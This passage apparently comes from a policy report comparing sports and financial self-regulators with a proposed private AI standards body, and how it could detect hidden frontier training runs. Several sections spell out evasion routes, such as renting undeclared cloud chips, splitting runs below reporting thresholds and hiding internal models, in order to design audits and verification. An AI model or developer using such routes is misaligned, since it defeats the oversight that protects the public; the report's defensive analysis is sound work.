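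The commission found that Manchester City had used sham contracts to inflate its revenue and reduce its costs by more than £900 million between 2009 and 2018, according to the Premier League's announcement in September. Leigh and Knowles report that, of about £950 million of commercial income in the club's accounts, the Abu Dhabi sponsors owed and paid only about £119 million themselves. City hid the true position from its auditors as well as from football's regulators, so for nine seasons the auditors signed off accounts that the commission considers false. An AI standards body that relies on accredited auditors could be misled in the same way.

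The League also charged City with four breaches of the duty to cooperate, and the commission upheld three. It concluded that the club had made "concerted efforts to stop and frustrate" the investigation. One breach was the club's failure to preserve emails between its chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, and a board member, Simon Pearce, even though the commission found no plan to conceal them, according to Goal.pl's *Ujawniono uzasadnienie sprawy Manchesteru City. Klub podważa orzeczenie*, a Polish account. This is a useful precedent because the League did not have to prove what the lost emails said or that anyone lost them deliberately. The charge that failed concerned making club officials available for interview, according to Sports Mole's *Man City issue official statement after Premier League release 958-page document* (2026).

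City denies all wrongdoing. It says its sponsors and the government of Abu Dhabi gave the commission evidence from the time showing that the government, not the club's owner, provided part of the sponsorship money. Sports Illustrated's *Premier League Reveal Full Decision on Man City’s Financial Breaches* reports that the commission rejected this explanation and found that Pearce had lied repeatedly in evidence. City could ask friendly sponsors to support its account, but the League, whose powers came from a contract, could not compel them to produce records that might contradict it.

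City appealed on 1 October and could still win. The League published the commission's full reasons on 6 December 2026. A three-member appeal board will hear the case shortly and should decide in the new year, and the commission will consider punishment separately, according to the Premier League's *Independent Commission's full decision on Manchester City* (2026). If the findings stand, the main difference between the two investigations will be that UEFA took leaked emails to a tribunal and the Premier League took the club's own files. UEFA's case took 16 months from the opening of the investigation to the CAS ruling, while the League's has taken eight years so far.

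### Payments that come from outside the game

American college sport now has a body whose main job is to police payments from outsiders to athletes. Under a court settlement approved in June 2025, universities can pay their athletes directly, up to an annual limit set at about $20.5 million per university for the first year. Athletes can also sell companies the right to use their name, image and likeness. Wealthy supporters can therefore get round the limit by paying a player a large sum for a token advertisement.

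The largest athletic conferences set up the College Sports Commission to prevent this. Athletes must report any outside deal worth $600 or more through an online system run by the accounting firm Deloitte. For deals with supporters and others closely tied to a university, the commission checks whether the payer has a genuine business purpose and whether the price falls within a normal range. An athlete who takes the money after the commission rejects a deal risks losing the right to play.

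This check covers only deals that athletes report. A supporter who pays a player in cash has no contract with the commission and can ignore its questions. The player has a duty to report the payment but a strong reason not to. The commission's anonymous tip line may help, since teammates and rival coaches hear about payments. A scheme in which AI developers report their own training runs would similarly miss any runs they didn't report.

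The universities' duty to cooperate has also been harder to establish than in professional leagues. In November 2025 the commission asked universities to sign an agreement binding them to its rules and investigations and limiting their right to sue over its decisions. The Texas attorney general urged universities in the state not to sign, and others hesitated. Many of these universities are public bodies that answer to state governments, so they cannot easily give up their right to go to court. A private body's powers over its members depend on their agreement, and those with the most to lose may be the slowest to agree.

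### What carries over to AI developers

Every hidden payment in these cases involved another party who could fall out with a partner, go bankrupt, keep copies of documents or talk to a journalist. Several of the arrangements an AI developer might hide also involve another party. A cloud provider knows about rented compute, a partner knows about a joint training run, and an evaluator knows who paid for a test. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public through the organisation that received it. The experience of sport is fairly encouraging for detecting such arrangements, provided that a standards body follows up its leads.

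The sports precedent is much less encouraging for detecting a skipped test or an internal model. No outside company needs to know about either, and no unpaid creditor will list them in a bankruptcy filing, so only employees could reveal them. Those employees would be in a similar position to Porter Fischer at the clinic, except that they have well-paid jobs and valuable shares to lose.

A small membership helps because each of the Premier League's 20 clubs and the NBA's 30 teams has a direct interest in catching a rival that cheats. Leigh and Knowles expect clubs that lost money through City's breaches to claim compensation. Burnley has already won such a claim against Everton, which has appealed. AI developers that lose customers to a rival's untested model have a similar grievance. Developers also hire each other's staff and rent from the same suppliers, so they may hear rumours that an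 outsider would not.

But a body can also be too small to use its strongest penalty. The Premier League could expel Manchester City and still stage a season with its other clubs. A Standards Authority that expelled one of its three planners would probably lose much of its funding and credibility. The other two would have to vote for the expulsion knowing their own conduct might be judged next.

The penalties also differ in kind. Thirty million dollars is trivial to Ballmer, one of the richest people in the world, but he can't buy back five draft picks. Leagues control points, places in competitions and the right to sign players, which matter greatly to their members and exist only inside the sport. An AI standards body would control a seal of approval. Losing that seal might hurt a developer nearly as much if governments or large customers refused to buy without it, but neither has promised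 to do so.

The most serious difference is that delay matters more for AI. If City loses its appeal, the commission can still deduct points for what the club did in 2010, and the punishment may deter others. But AI developers replace their models within months, so a finding in 2034 that a developer had skipped a safety test in 2026 would come far too late to prevent harm from the model. A standards body could shorten the process by requiring members to keep specified records, deliver them within days and argue about confidentiality afterwards. Sports bodies tend to add such provisions after a long dispute, but an AI body could include them from the start.

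### England's statutory regulator

English football's leagues have strong advantages as private regulators, including valuable membership, enforceable contracts and rivals eager to report each other. Parliament still created a statutory regulator to work beside them. The Football Governance Act, which became law in July 2025, set up the Independent Football Regulator to cover the top five divisions of the men's game. Ministers were responding mainly to club failures and the European Super League, rather than to hidden sponsorship. Several clubs had collapsed or nearly collapsed, including Bury, which lost its place in the league in 2019, and six leading clubs, including Manchester City, had tried to join the breakaway Super League in 2021.

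Even a football club can threaten to leave, as that episode showed. The six clubs backed down within days because their supporters were furious, but their plan would have weakened the bodies that regulated them. Under the Act, a club will need a licence to compete, and the regulator can forbid clubs to join competitions it has not approved, so a club can no longer escape regulation by starting a new league.

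The regulator also has the compulsory powers that the leagues lack. It can issue notices requiring people outside the clubs, including owners, to provide information, and fine those who do not comply. In an investigation it can question witnesses, and with a warrant it can search premises. Anyone who destroys evidence or knowingly supplies false information risks prosecution. The Premier League spent more than two years arguing over whether City had to hand over documents. Recipients of the regulator's notices can dispute the scope of a notice, but their duty to answer comes from Parliament and does not depend on any agreement they have signed.

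A sponsor with no staff or assets in Britain could probably ignore a notice from the regulator, which would have little to seize and no easy way to bring a foreign executive to court. The regulator exists to keep clubs solvent and protect their heritage, while the Premier League still enforces its own spending rules. If another club disguised its owner's money as sponsorship, the League would still have to investigate under its contract with the club, and the sponsor would still have no duty to answer its questions.

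## Where do financial self-regulators get their investigative powers?

Like the Premier League, FINRA has no subpoena power. It gets information from stockbrokers through a membership rule, Rule 8210, and can end the career of a broker who refuses to answer. The rule is much stronger than similar rules in sport because the federal Securities Exchange Act of 1934 leaves brokers almost no way to stay in business outside FINRA.

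### Rule 8210 step by step

The rule covers member firms and their "associated persons", who include partners, directors, branch managers and others working in a firm's securities business. It also covers people who have left, usually for two years after their registration ends, so a broker cannot avoid questions by resigning. It applies wherever in the world these people or their records are, according to FINRA's *Compliance With Information and Testimony Requests* (2025).

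FINRA's staff can use the rule in routine examinations as well as investigations, so they don't have to suspect wrongdoing first. They can ask for written answers, order someone to testify under oath at a place they choose, and copy any records in that person's "possession, custody or control". Control can extend to some records that outsiders hold. According to FINRA's *Information and Testimony Requests*, a document is generally under a firm's control if the firm has the legal right or the ability to obtain it on demand. A firm that pays another company to store its emails therefore has to retrieve them if FINRA asks, although FINRA cannot demand them from the storage company.

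Some countries, including China, France and Switzerland, have laws that can forbid people to answer a foreign regulator. FINRA makes no exception for these laws. If it sees a possible conflict when a firm applies to join, it requires assurances that the firm and its staff will be able to comply.

If someone doesn't answer a FINRA inquiry, it may end in a fast procedure under Rule 9552 (Singer, 2018, *FINRA Rule 8210 and FINRA Rule 9552 Analysis by Bill Singer Esq*). Staff send a notice that gives the recipient 21 days to comply or ask for a hearing. If the recipient does neither, FINRA suspends them. If they haven't asked FINRA to lift the suspension within three months of the notice, FINRA automatically bars an individual or expels a firm. FINRA can also bring an ordinary disciplinary case, and its guidelines make a bar the standard penalty for an individual who does not respond at all.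 Untruthful or incomplete answers can also lead to a bar.

FINRA can punish a broker for withholding information without proving the misconduct it was asking about. The broker can expect a penalty as severe as the one for almost any offence the records might reveal, so in the terms used earlier, R is at least as large as F. Manchester City, by contrast, was only fined for obstructing UEFA.

Barring a broker for refusing to testify punishes the refusal but does not produce the evidence. A broker who expects criminal charges may prefer losing the job to giving sworn testimony that prosecutors could later obtain. FINRA then removes a probably dishonest broker from the industry but may never learn what happened to the clients' money. An AI standards body that expelled a developer for withholding records about a dangerous model would likewise learn nothing more about the model.

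A barred broker cannot work for any member firm, and anyone can look up the bar in FINRA's public database. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, FINRA's orders often trigger "statutory disqualification", a status under the Exchange Act that can keep someone out of the industry. FINRA depends heavily on the threat of exclusion because it cannot go to court to collect its fines, as a federal appeals court ruled in 2011. Someone who has left the industry for good can ignore FINRA's questions and fines.

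### The law behind the rule

Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulatory associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began work the following year. Joining was optional, though members could refuse to give non-members the discounts they gave each other. In 1964 Congress told the SEC to regulate the brokers who had not joined. Brokers could then choose between the association and direct SEC regulation until 1983, when Congress required nearly all brokers dealing with the public to join. Since then, membership (V in the earlier calculation) has been worth roughly as much as a broker's whole business. FINRA replaced the association in 2007, and "FINRA" refers to both below.

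The Exchange Act also gives the SEC oversight of FINRA. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and then to a federal appeals court. In 2009 one appeals court upheld the expulsion of PAZ Securities and the bar on its president for failing to respond to requests for information. The SEC has called Rule 8210 an "essential cornerstone" of FINRA's ability to police the markets. Brokers have challenged FINRA on constitutional grounds, and in 2024 an appeals court stopped it from expelling one firm before the SEC could review the decision.

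The SEC supervises even small changes to the rule. FINRA used to mail paper copies of its requests to firms that already received them electronically. To stop in May 2026, it had to file the change with the SEC, which invited public comments and could have suspended the change within 60 days, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026).

The SEC can also subpoena banks, customers, phone companies and anyone else in the United States with relevant evidence, so FINRA can refer a case to the SEC when non-members hold the evidence. In 2014 FINRA referred more than 700 fraud cases to federal and state agencies, according to JD Supra. As its planners describe it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no supervisor to take over such cases.

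### What FINRA could not see at Madoff's firm

Bernard Madoff owned a broker-dealer that belonged to FINRA. On a separate floor, he ran an investment advisory business that was a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. According to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, FINRA examined the broker-dealer at least every other year for 20 years and did not find the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when customers' accounts showed about $64 billion, most of which did not exist.

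FINRA's board asked four of its members to review what had gone wrong. In *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009) mainly blamed a lack of jurisdiction. FINRA could not enforce the law on investment advisers, and it had no direct right to information from banks or hedge funds. Rule 8210 let it inspect the books of certain direct owners of a member firm, but not those of companies under common control with the firm. FINRA had chosen some of these limits itself. The New York Stock Exchange's old rules had covered companies under common control, and the Exchange Act would have allowed FINRA to apply similar rules to all its members.

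Madoff's firm told FINRA that it had no customer accounts. When an examiner asked for bank statements in 2007, the firm supplied those from the Bank of New York and left out its accounts at JP Morgan Chase, through which the fraud ran. By then the SEC had made the firm register as an investment adviser. FINRA operated the registration database under a contract with the SEC, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to the firm's entries.

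The same examiner saw one sign of the fraud. The firm had reported about $8 million in commissions, which it had never reported before and which were odd for a firm that said it traded only for itself. FINRA's software flagged new types of income only if they exceeded 25% of a firm's revenue, and the commissions made up 23%. The examiner asked about them anyway, was told that they came from trades for a London affiliate, and did not investigate further. Madoff had actually sent the money from a JP Morgan account to London and back. Rule 8210 entitled the examiner to demand records of the trades, which the firm could not have produced honestly.

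### Five warnings about Stanford

FINRA had far more warning about Allen Stanford, whose Houston broker-dealer was also a member. The firm sold certificates of deposit (CDs) issued by a bank that Stanford owned in Antigua. CDs are normally safe, fixed-term bank deposits. The bank claimed steady high returns from investments it would not describe. Commissions on the CDs made up 38% to 68% of the firm's revenue from 2003 to 2008. The table draws on the review by Bowsher and colleagues.

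| Date | Warning | What FINRA did |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2003 | A former employee said in an arbitration that the firm had pressed him to move clients' money to Antigua, and the arbitrators referred the case to FINRA | Examined the firm that year, with no sign that anyone contacted him |
| September 2003 | An anonymous insider described a "massive Ponzi scheme" | Decided that it had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC |
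| December 2004 | Another former employee said she lost her job for refusing to sell the CDs, and an SEC lawyer told FINRA that the SEC was investigating | Discussed calling the SEC, but kept no record of a call |
| July 2005 | The SEC's Fort Worth office sent a five-page letter saying that the CDs appeared "too good to be true" | Opened an examination, which ended in a $10,000 fine over advertising |
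| August 2005 | A letter from Venezuela said the CDs were really a hedge fund | Added the letter to the file, with no sign of a follow-up |

Less than two years after FINRA sent the anonymous letter to the SEC, the SEC asked FINRA for help. The head of FINRA's Dallas office told the reviewers she was shocked by the request. If the SEC was struggling even with subpoena power, she didn't see how FINRA could succeed without it. She did not tell the SEC this at the time.

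Her staff focused on whether the CDs legally counted as securities and concluded that FINRA probably couldn't prove it. The question was debatable, but FINRA had other ways to investigate. Stanford was the firm's sole director, so FINRA could have questioned him under Rule 8210. It could have checked whether customers were selling shares to buy the CDs, which would have brought the sales under securities law. Its general rule on honest dealing also covers misconduct that doesn't involve securities. The bank in Antigua was not a member, and FINRA would have had great difficulty getting its records, but the staff could have learned more in Texas. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the CDs in October 2004 and $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut down the sales in February 2009.

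Bowsher and colleagues, who sat on FINRA's board, wanted Congress to give FINRA authority over investment advisers. Congress considered such a bill in 2012 but did not pass it. The board members had an obvious reason to attribute FINRA's failures to a lack of power, although their account of the Stanford case is unflattering to FINRA. The SEC already had authority over advisers and could issue subpoenas, but it did no better. Its inspector general found that staff had received detailed complaints about Madoff for years without checking his trades with an independent source, and that its Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford since 1997.

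The review's most useful advice for an AI body is that FINRA should end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms". Examiners could have compared a firm's statements with records from its banks and auditors. But FINRA had no power over these third parties, so the review suggested working with other regulators to get the third parties' consent.

### Who gets punished

A self-regulator with access to records is not obliged to use them. Investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on issuing shares, have to register with FINRA like other brokers. Tuch (2015), in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, found that they made up 18 of the 4,116 individuals FINRA sanctioned between January 2008 and June 2013, or 0.4%, even though that period includes the financial crisis. Ten of them had mistreated clients in some way. None had been advising on the takeover of a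 public company or a registered share offering, investment bankers' most important work.

FINRA also sanctioned 1,645 firms, 16 of them over their investment banking. In nine of those cases, the firm had failed to keep confidential information within its investment banking division, which doesn't necessarily mean that a banker misused it. When JP Morgan let three managing directors work without registering, FINRA fined the bank $125,000 and identified the three only as MD1, MD2 and MD3, although they were the ones required to register.

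A low count could mean that few investment bankers broke the rules, but Tuch argues otherwise. He cites studies in which banks appeared to trade on their clients' secrets, and Delaware judgments criticising particular bankers, none of whom had a disciplinary record with FINRA. This evidence of misconduct is indirect, though, and FINRA does not publish how many of its roughly 630,000 registered people were investment bankers, so nobody can say whether they were less likely than other brokers to be punished.

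Tuch's explanations are partly about information. FINRA seems to rely heavily on complaints, and a company's managers have less reason to complain than a pensioner who has lost savings. FINRA also cannot compel a banker's client to hand over documents or testify, although it could compel the bankers themselves throughout. Tuch thinks FINRA's staff knew little about investment banking and may have treated bankers as an elite, which is plausible but, as he admits, somewhat speculative. Lack of money was probably not the main obstacle, since FINRA had investments worth about $2 billion.

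In *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation*, a summary of the study, Tuch calls the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure but wants to keep it and put a specialist body or unit in charge. The essay *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* uses his count to argue against Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded AI body. The comparison is a fair warning, but the count is more than a decade old and covers only one part of FINRA's work. An AI body would also find it harder to overlook its most powerful members, because it would have very few other members.

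### When auditors checked each other

Charles Bowsher, who chaired the FINRA review, had been the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board, part of a weaker system of self-regulation that had collapsed. The American accounting profession set up the board in 1977, when Congress was considering regulating auditors. The board oversaw peer review, in which each audit firm hired another every three years to check its quality controls. It could not compel testimony, demand documents or discipline firms.

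The firms funded the board through their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to check whether the largest firms were obeying rules against financial ties to the companies they audited. The institute's section for firms with listed clients refused to pay for the work. A reviewer with a statutory right to documents and independent funding could have gone ahead without the firms' goodwill.

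Peer reviewers also left out audits that were the subject of lawsuits, the ones most likely to have gone wrong. No large firm had ever failed a review. In January 2002, weeks after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents the previous autumn. The board voted to dissolve itself that January, in protest at the SEC chairman's plan for a new private body, which he had made without consulting it.

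Congress replaced this arrangement in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, like FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. An audit firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States, and to register, it must agree to cooperate. The PCAOB inspects the biggest firms every year and the others at least every three years. It can demand documents and testimony from firms and their staff, and a firm that refuses can lose its registration.

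Under the Act, the PCAOB can also ask an audit firm's client, or anyone else, for documents or testimony. If they refuse, it can ask the SEC to issue a subpoena. Most of the PCAOB's funding comes from fees the law imposes on listed companies, so the audit firms cannot cut off its budget.

The PCAOB's inspectors have found far more problems than the peer reviewers did. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. Inspectors seek out risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspections mattered enough to KPMG that its partners obtained leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this in 2019.

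Even so, for more than a decade Chinese authorities stopped the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, although the firms were legally required to cooperate. The authorities gave way only in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

### LIBOR and the banks' private messages

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) from 1986. LIBOR was meant to measure what banks paid to borrow from each other, and lenders around the world used it to set interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow. The association's agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest.

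Suppose 16 banks submit rates from 5.00% to 5.15%, each 0.01 points above the last. The middle eight run from 5.04% to 5.11% and average 5.075%. If the bank at 5.11% submits 4.99% instead, the middle eight run from 5.03% to 5.10% and the average falls to 5.065%. On a contract covering $10 billion for three months, this difference of 0.01 points is worth

$10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000

A trader with such a contract therefore had good reason to ask a colleague to submit a lower rate. During the financial crisis, banks had another motive to submit low rates, because a high rate suggested that other banks did not trust them.

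The association published every bank's submission, but the reasons for each one were in emails and chat messages between traders and the staff who submitted the rates, and the association had no power to demand those messages. It could remove a bank from the panel, but the banks were its members, and the committee that oversaw LIBOR included people from the panel banks. When journalists and central bankers raised doubts in 2008, the association reviewed the system and left most of it unchanged.

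British and American authorities could demand the messages because they already had legal powers over the banks. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay them about £290 million. Other banks later paid penalties totalling billions of dollars. A government review that September recommended taking LIBOR away from the association. From April 2013 running the rate was a regulated activity in Britain, and deliberately making a misleading submission was a crime.

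An AI standards body that collected only test scores from its members would be in much the same position as the association.

### Why the Takeover Panel managed without compulsory powers

The UK's Panel on Takeovers and Mergers is the best example of a private regulator working without the law behind it. The Bank of England and leading financial institutions set it up in 1968 to write and enforce a code for company takeovers. For 38 years it had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it regulated. In a 1986 case a senior judge, Sir John Donaldson, marvelled that it operated "without visible means of legal support", though he also held that the courts could review its decisions.

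The Panel rarely had to look for breaches. Takeovers are public, and the target company, rival bidders and shareholders all have money at stake, so their advisers watch for any breach that might help their side. The Panel could question both sides and rule within days, while the bid was still open. Some evidence also came through company law, which let a listed company demand to know who really owned its shares and ask a court to freeze the shares of anyone who refused to say.

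The Panel had no legal powers of its own for most of its history, so its sanctions also relied on institutions that did. Bidders need banks, brokers and lawyers, and in London these were a small group of firms that expected to appear before the Panel again. Those firms depended on the Bank of England and the Stock Exchange, which backed the Panel. Later, financial regulators' rules forbade firms from acting for a bidder who seemed unlikely to obey the code, a sanction known as cold-shouldering.

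An AI standards body would meet only one of these conditions, a small circle of firms that deal with each other repeatedly. Its members' internal tests would have no such audience.

The Panel did badly when a breach was secret. In 1986 the brewer Guinness won a takeover battle for the drinks company Distillers after secretly arranging for friendly investors to buy Guinness shares and promising to cover their losses. This held up the value of Guinness's offer, which consisted partly of its own shares. The scheme came to light after Ivan Boesky, an American speculator who had taken part, confessed to the SEC in a different case. British government inspectors, who could compel witnesses to answer, then investigated. Once others had supplied the facts, the Panel ruled on a related breach in 1989, and Guinness had to pay former Distillers shareholders about £85 million.

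The Panel gained its legal powers in 2006 in response to a European directive, not a scandal. The directive required every member state to give its takeover authority the powers it needed. Under the Companies Act 2006, the Panel can require any person to produce documents or information that it reasonably needs, except legally privileged material. It can ask a court to enforce these demands and its rulings.

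The Panel first used the courts this way against Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa who led a group that bought control of the Scottish football club Rangers. It ruled that King had acted together with other investors and had to offer to buy out the remaining shareholders. He did not make the offer, and because his home and assets were abroad, he was less exposed to disapproval in London than most bidders. In December 2017 a Scottish court ordered him to make the offer, and he did so in 2019. The Panel then cold-shouldered him for four years.

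## How far could contracts and other sources make up for missing powers?

The Takeover Panel could count on rival bidders to report breaches. A private AI standards body would have to arrange its own sources of information, mostly by contract. Suppose a developer joins such a body and promises to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP. It then rents 40,000 chips from a cloud provider that has no agreement with the body, trains a model on them and leaves the run out of its report. At an effective 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips pass the threshold after

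10^26 ÷ (40,000 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A 30-day run on 40,000 chips would cost $72 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour. Scaling down Epoch AI's figures for larger sites suggests that the chips would draw roughly 35 to 50 megawatts, so satellite analysts could easily miss them.

### What a membership contract could demand

The membership contract could go further than the sports leagues' duty to cooperate. An audit clause could let the body's staff inspect a member's accounts, compute contracts and job records at a few days' notice, without first suspecting a violation. If the clause used FINRA's wording and covered records under a member's control, the member would also have to get its usage records from a provider and its statements from a bank.

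An accountant with a complete list of a member's payments would probably ask about $72 million sent to an unfamiliar cloud company. But the payment might not be on the list, because a partner could pay the bill or the provider could accept shares or early access to the model instead of cash. The contract would therefore have to cover subsidiaries, joint ventures and payments in kind. FINRA missed Madoff's fraud partly because its authority stopped at his broker-dealer.

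An audit depends on the records a member keeps. The contract could require a log entry for each large run, with the model version, the number of chips, the dates and the person who approved it, and could make a missing entry a breach in itself. To make later edits detectable, members could send the body a cryptographic hash of each day's log, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but if the body later obtained the log, it could check that nobody had rewritten it. A hash would not help if the member never logged the run.

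Executives could also swear that the compute report was complete. A false statement to a private body would probably not be perjury, which generally requires an oath that the law authorises, but it would breach the contract and might support a fraud claim. A chief executive could also sign without knowing the facts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check compliance with an international halt to AI research, and several would suit a private body. One is to collect attestations from at least five employees in different divisions. If each had an independent 20% chance of refusing to sign a false statement, the chance that at least one refused would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. This works only if the signatories would know about any unreported compute. The body should therefore choose the people who approve payments and schedule training,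 since five researchers from unrelated teams could all sign a false statement in good faith.

If a member refuses to hand over records, the contract could automatically suspend its seal of approval once a deadline of, say, ten days has passed, and leave arguments about confidentiality until afterwards. This would avoid a delay like the two years the Premier League spent arguing over documents. It would not catch a member that answers every request promptly but falsely denies that the rental contract exists.

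### Deposits

A deposit would help with members that resign to avoid a penalty. Each member would place money with an independent trustee when it joined, and would lose it for defined breaches, including leaving in the middle of an investigation. If D is the deposit, the largest penalty the body can impose rises from V to V + D, and the condition for deterring a breach becomes

p ≥ G ÷ (V + D)

In the earlier example, with a gain of $200 million and membership worth $500 million, the body had to catch 40% of breaches. A deposit of $500 million would lower this to 20%. If the body caught only 5% of breaches, the deposit would have to be $3.5 billion.

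American courts would be reluctant to enforce a forfeiture that large, because they generally refuse to uphold a sum fixed in a contract if it is far out of proportion to the harm the parties could have expected. A member could argue that an unreported run had harmed nobody. Large deposits would also keep out small developers unless the body scaled deposits to revenue. The forfeited money should not go to the other members, because they would then profit from finding a rival guilty.

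The deposit makes a member less willing to refuse an audit, and it could pay for rewards to people who report breaches, but it gives the body no information by itself.

### Employees and their confidentiality agreements

The engineers who move data to the site and restart failed jobs would know about the rented chips, and so would the lawyers who drafted the contract. Any of them could tell the body the provider's name, which is the fact it most needs.

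Most of these people will have signed confidentiality agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade staff to reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI abandoned the practice and released former employees from these agreements, but ordinary promises to protect trade secrets remain common, for good reasons. Federal law shields workers who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation, but this protection does not cover disclosures to a private standards body.

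Members could fix much of this in the membership contract. It could release current and former staff from confidentiality for anything they tell the body, and give them the right to enforce that release. It could also require members to send current employees to interviews. The body could punish a member for retaliating, but it could not give anyone their job back, which a court applying a whistleblower law might do.

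The body could also pay for information. Scher points to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Ten per cent of a forfeited $500 million deposit would be $50 million, which might persuade even an engineer with valuable shares to come forward. Rewards would attract speculative tips, so the body would need to check each one before accusing anybody.

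Staff who speak out do not necessarily provide evidence. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, partly because, according to Coxon, the people building AI sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity by 2030 (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Such a warning can move public opinion, but an investigator needs specifics such as a project, a date or a supplier, which confidentiality agreements protect.

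### Chip makers and cloud providers

Chip makers could report their sales, but they often sell through server manufacturers, and the buyers rent the chips to others. Nvidia's records could help the body list companies with enough chips for a reportable run, but the records would rarely show who used the chips in a given month.

Cloud providers know much more, since they can count a customer's chip-hours from billing records without seeing its code. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours at the speed assumed here. Providers that signed an agreement with the body could report any customer that used more than, say, 10 million in a quarter. The body would then ask the customer to explain the usage, since serving a popular chatbot could also exceed that figure. A member could stay under the threshold by splitting the run among three providers, at about 9 million each, so the body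 would also need to collect reports of smaller amounts and add them up across providers.

Providers have some reason not to sign. Customers value secrecy, and a provider that refused to report could attract those with something to hide. The body could require members to put a clause in every rental contract that obliges the provider to report. But a member planning a secret run would leave the clause out, and the body would have no contract to enforce. The body could also require members to rent only from providers that report, though it would still have to find out when a member rented elsewhere.

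Some providers compete with the companies they would report on. Google, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so Google's usage reports would have to go to the body's own staff rather than to a committee of members.

### Technical verification

Technical methods could check what a member does with the chips it has declared. Under a method the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. An inspector could repeat small parts of the run and check that the results matched the snapshots. This would expose a developer that misdescribed a training run, but it would need secure chips and a reliable count of them.

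Scher also proposes having an AI system read a developer's code and experiment logs and report only possible breaches to human inspectors. This would protect trade secrets better than letting inspectors read everything. Scher acknowledges that it would be hard to make sure that the review happens every time and that nobody can trick the system.

Neither method would detect the 40,000 rented chips, because the member has not declared them. The body could address this by requiring a verified record of how each model was trained before the model is released. A model trained on hidden chips would not have such a record. This is probably the most useful thing technical verification could add. It would not cover models that stay inside the company, though, and a member could use a hidden model to generate training data for a declared one.

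Small experiments are likely to go undetected. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, using around 10^21 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 100,000 times higher. Researchers need far more compute to confirm that an idea works at scale, so a compute rule has a realistic chance of detecting those larger tests.

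### Arbitration subpoenas

By agreeing to arbitrate disputes, members can use a subpoena power that Congress created and that they could not create by contract. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, arbitrators may summon "any person" to appear before them as a witness and bring relevant documents. If the person refuses, a federal court can compel them to appear or punish them. A body that suspected the member of hiding the run could therefore bring a claim for breach of contract and ask the arbitrators to summon the cloud provider.

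The body needs a claim before it can use this power, so it cannot summon every provider in the country to see whether anything turns up. The arbitrators would also have to be independent, and a disciplinary panel made up of the body's own staff might not qualify. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether arbitrators can order outsiders to hand over documents before a hearing. The court covering California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, ruled in 2017 that they cannot, and the courts covering New York and Pennsylvania agree. The appeals court based in St Louis has allowed it.

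Arbitrators can get around the timing rule by holding an early hearing just to receive documents, with the provider's records manager as the witness. The arbitrators may have to travel, because a subpoena generally cannot make a witness go more than 100 miles, and another appeals court has ruled out attendance by video. This is slow and expensive, but the sums at stake would justify it.

A foreign company with no presence in the United States could ignore the summons. The arbitrators could order the member to ask the provider for its records, as arbitrators ordered Manchester City to make enquiries of third parties, but the provider could still refuse.

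The point at which the inquiry stops therefore depends on what the body knows about the provider.

| What the body knows | Its best next step | Where the inquiry stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody has talked | Routine audit of the member | At accounts that look complete |
| There was a secret run, but not who hosted it | Interviews and a search of payments | At the member's denial, unless a payment or a witness identifies the provider |
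| The name of a foreign provider | A letter to the provider and an order that the member request the records | At the provider's refusal |
| The name of an American provider | A claim in arbitration and a summons | It can reach the usage records, perhaps after months |

If a foreign provider does not supply its records, the arbitrators can still count this against the member, but that is fair only if the member could have obtained them. The contract could address this by letting members rent only from providers whose records they have a right to demand.

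### The antitrust limit on pressure from members

The members, who are among the largest buyers of computing in the world, could also press a provider that won't answer by agreeing not to rent from any company that keeps its records closed. This would be a group boycott, which American antitrust law treats with great suspicion.

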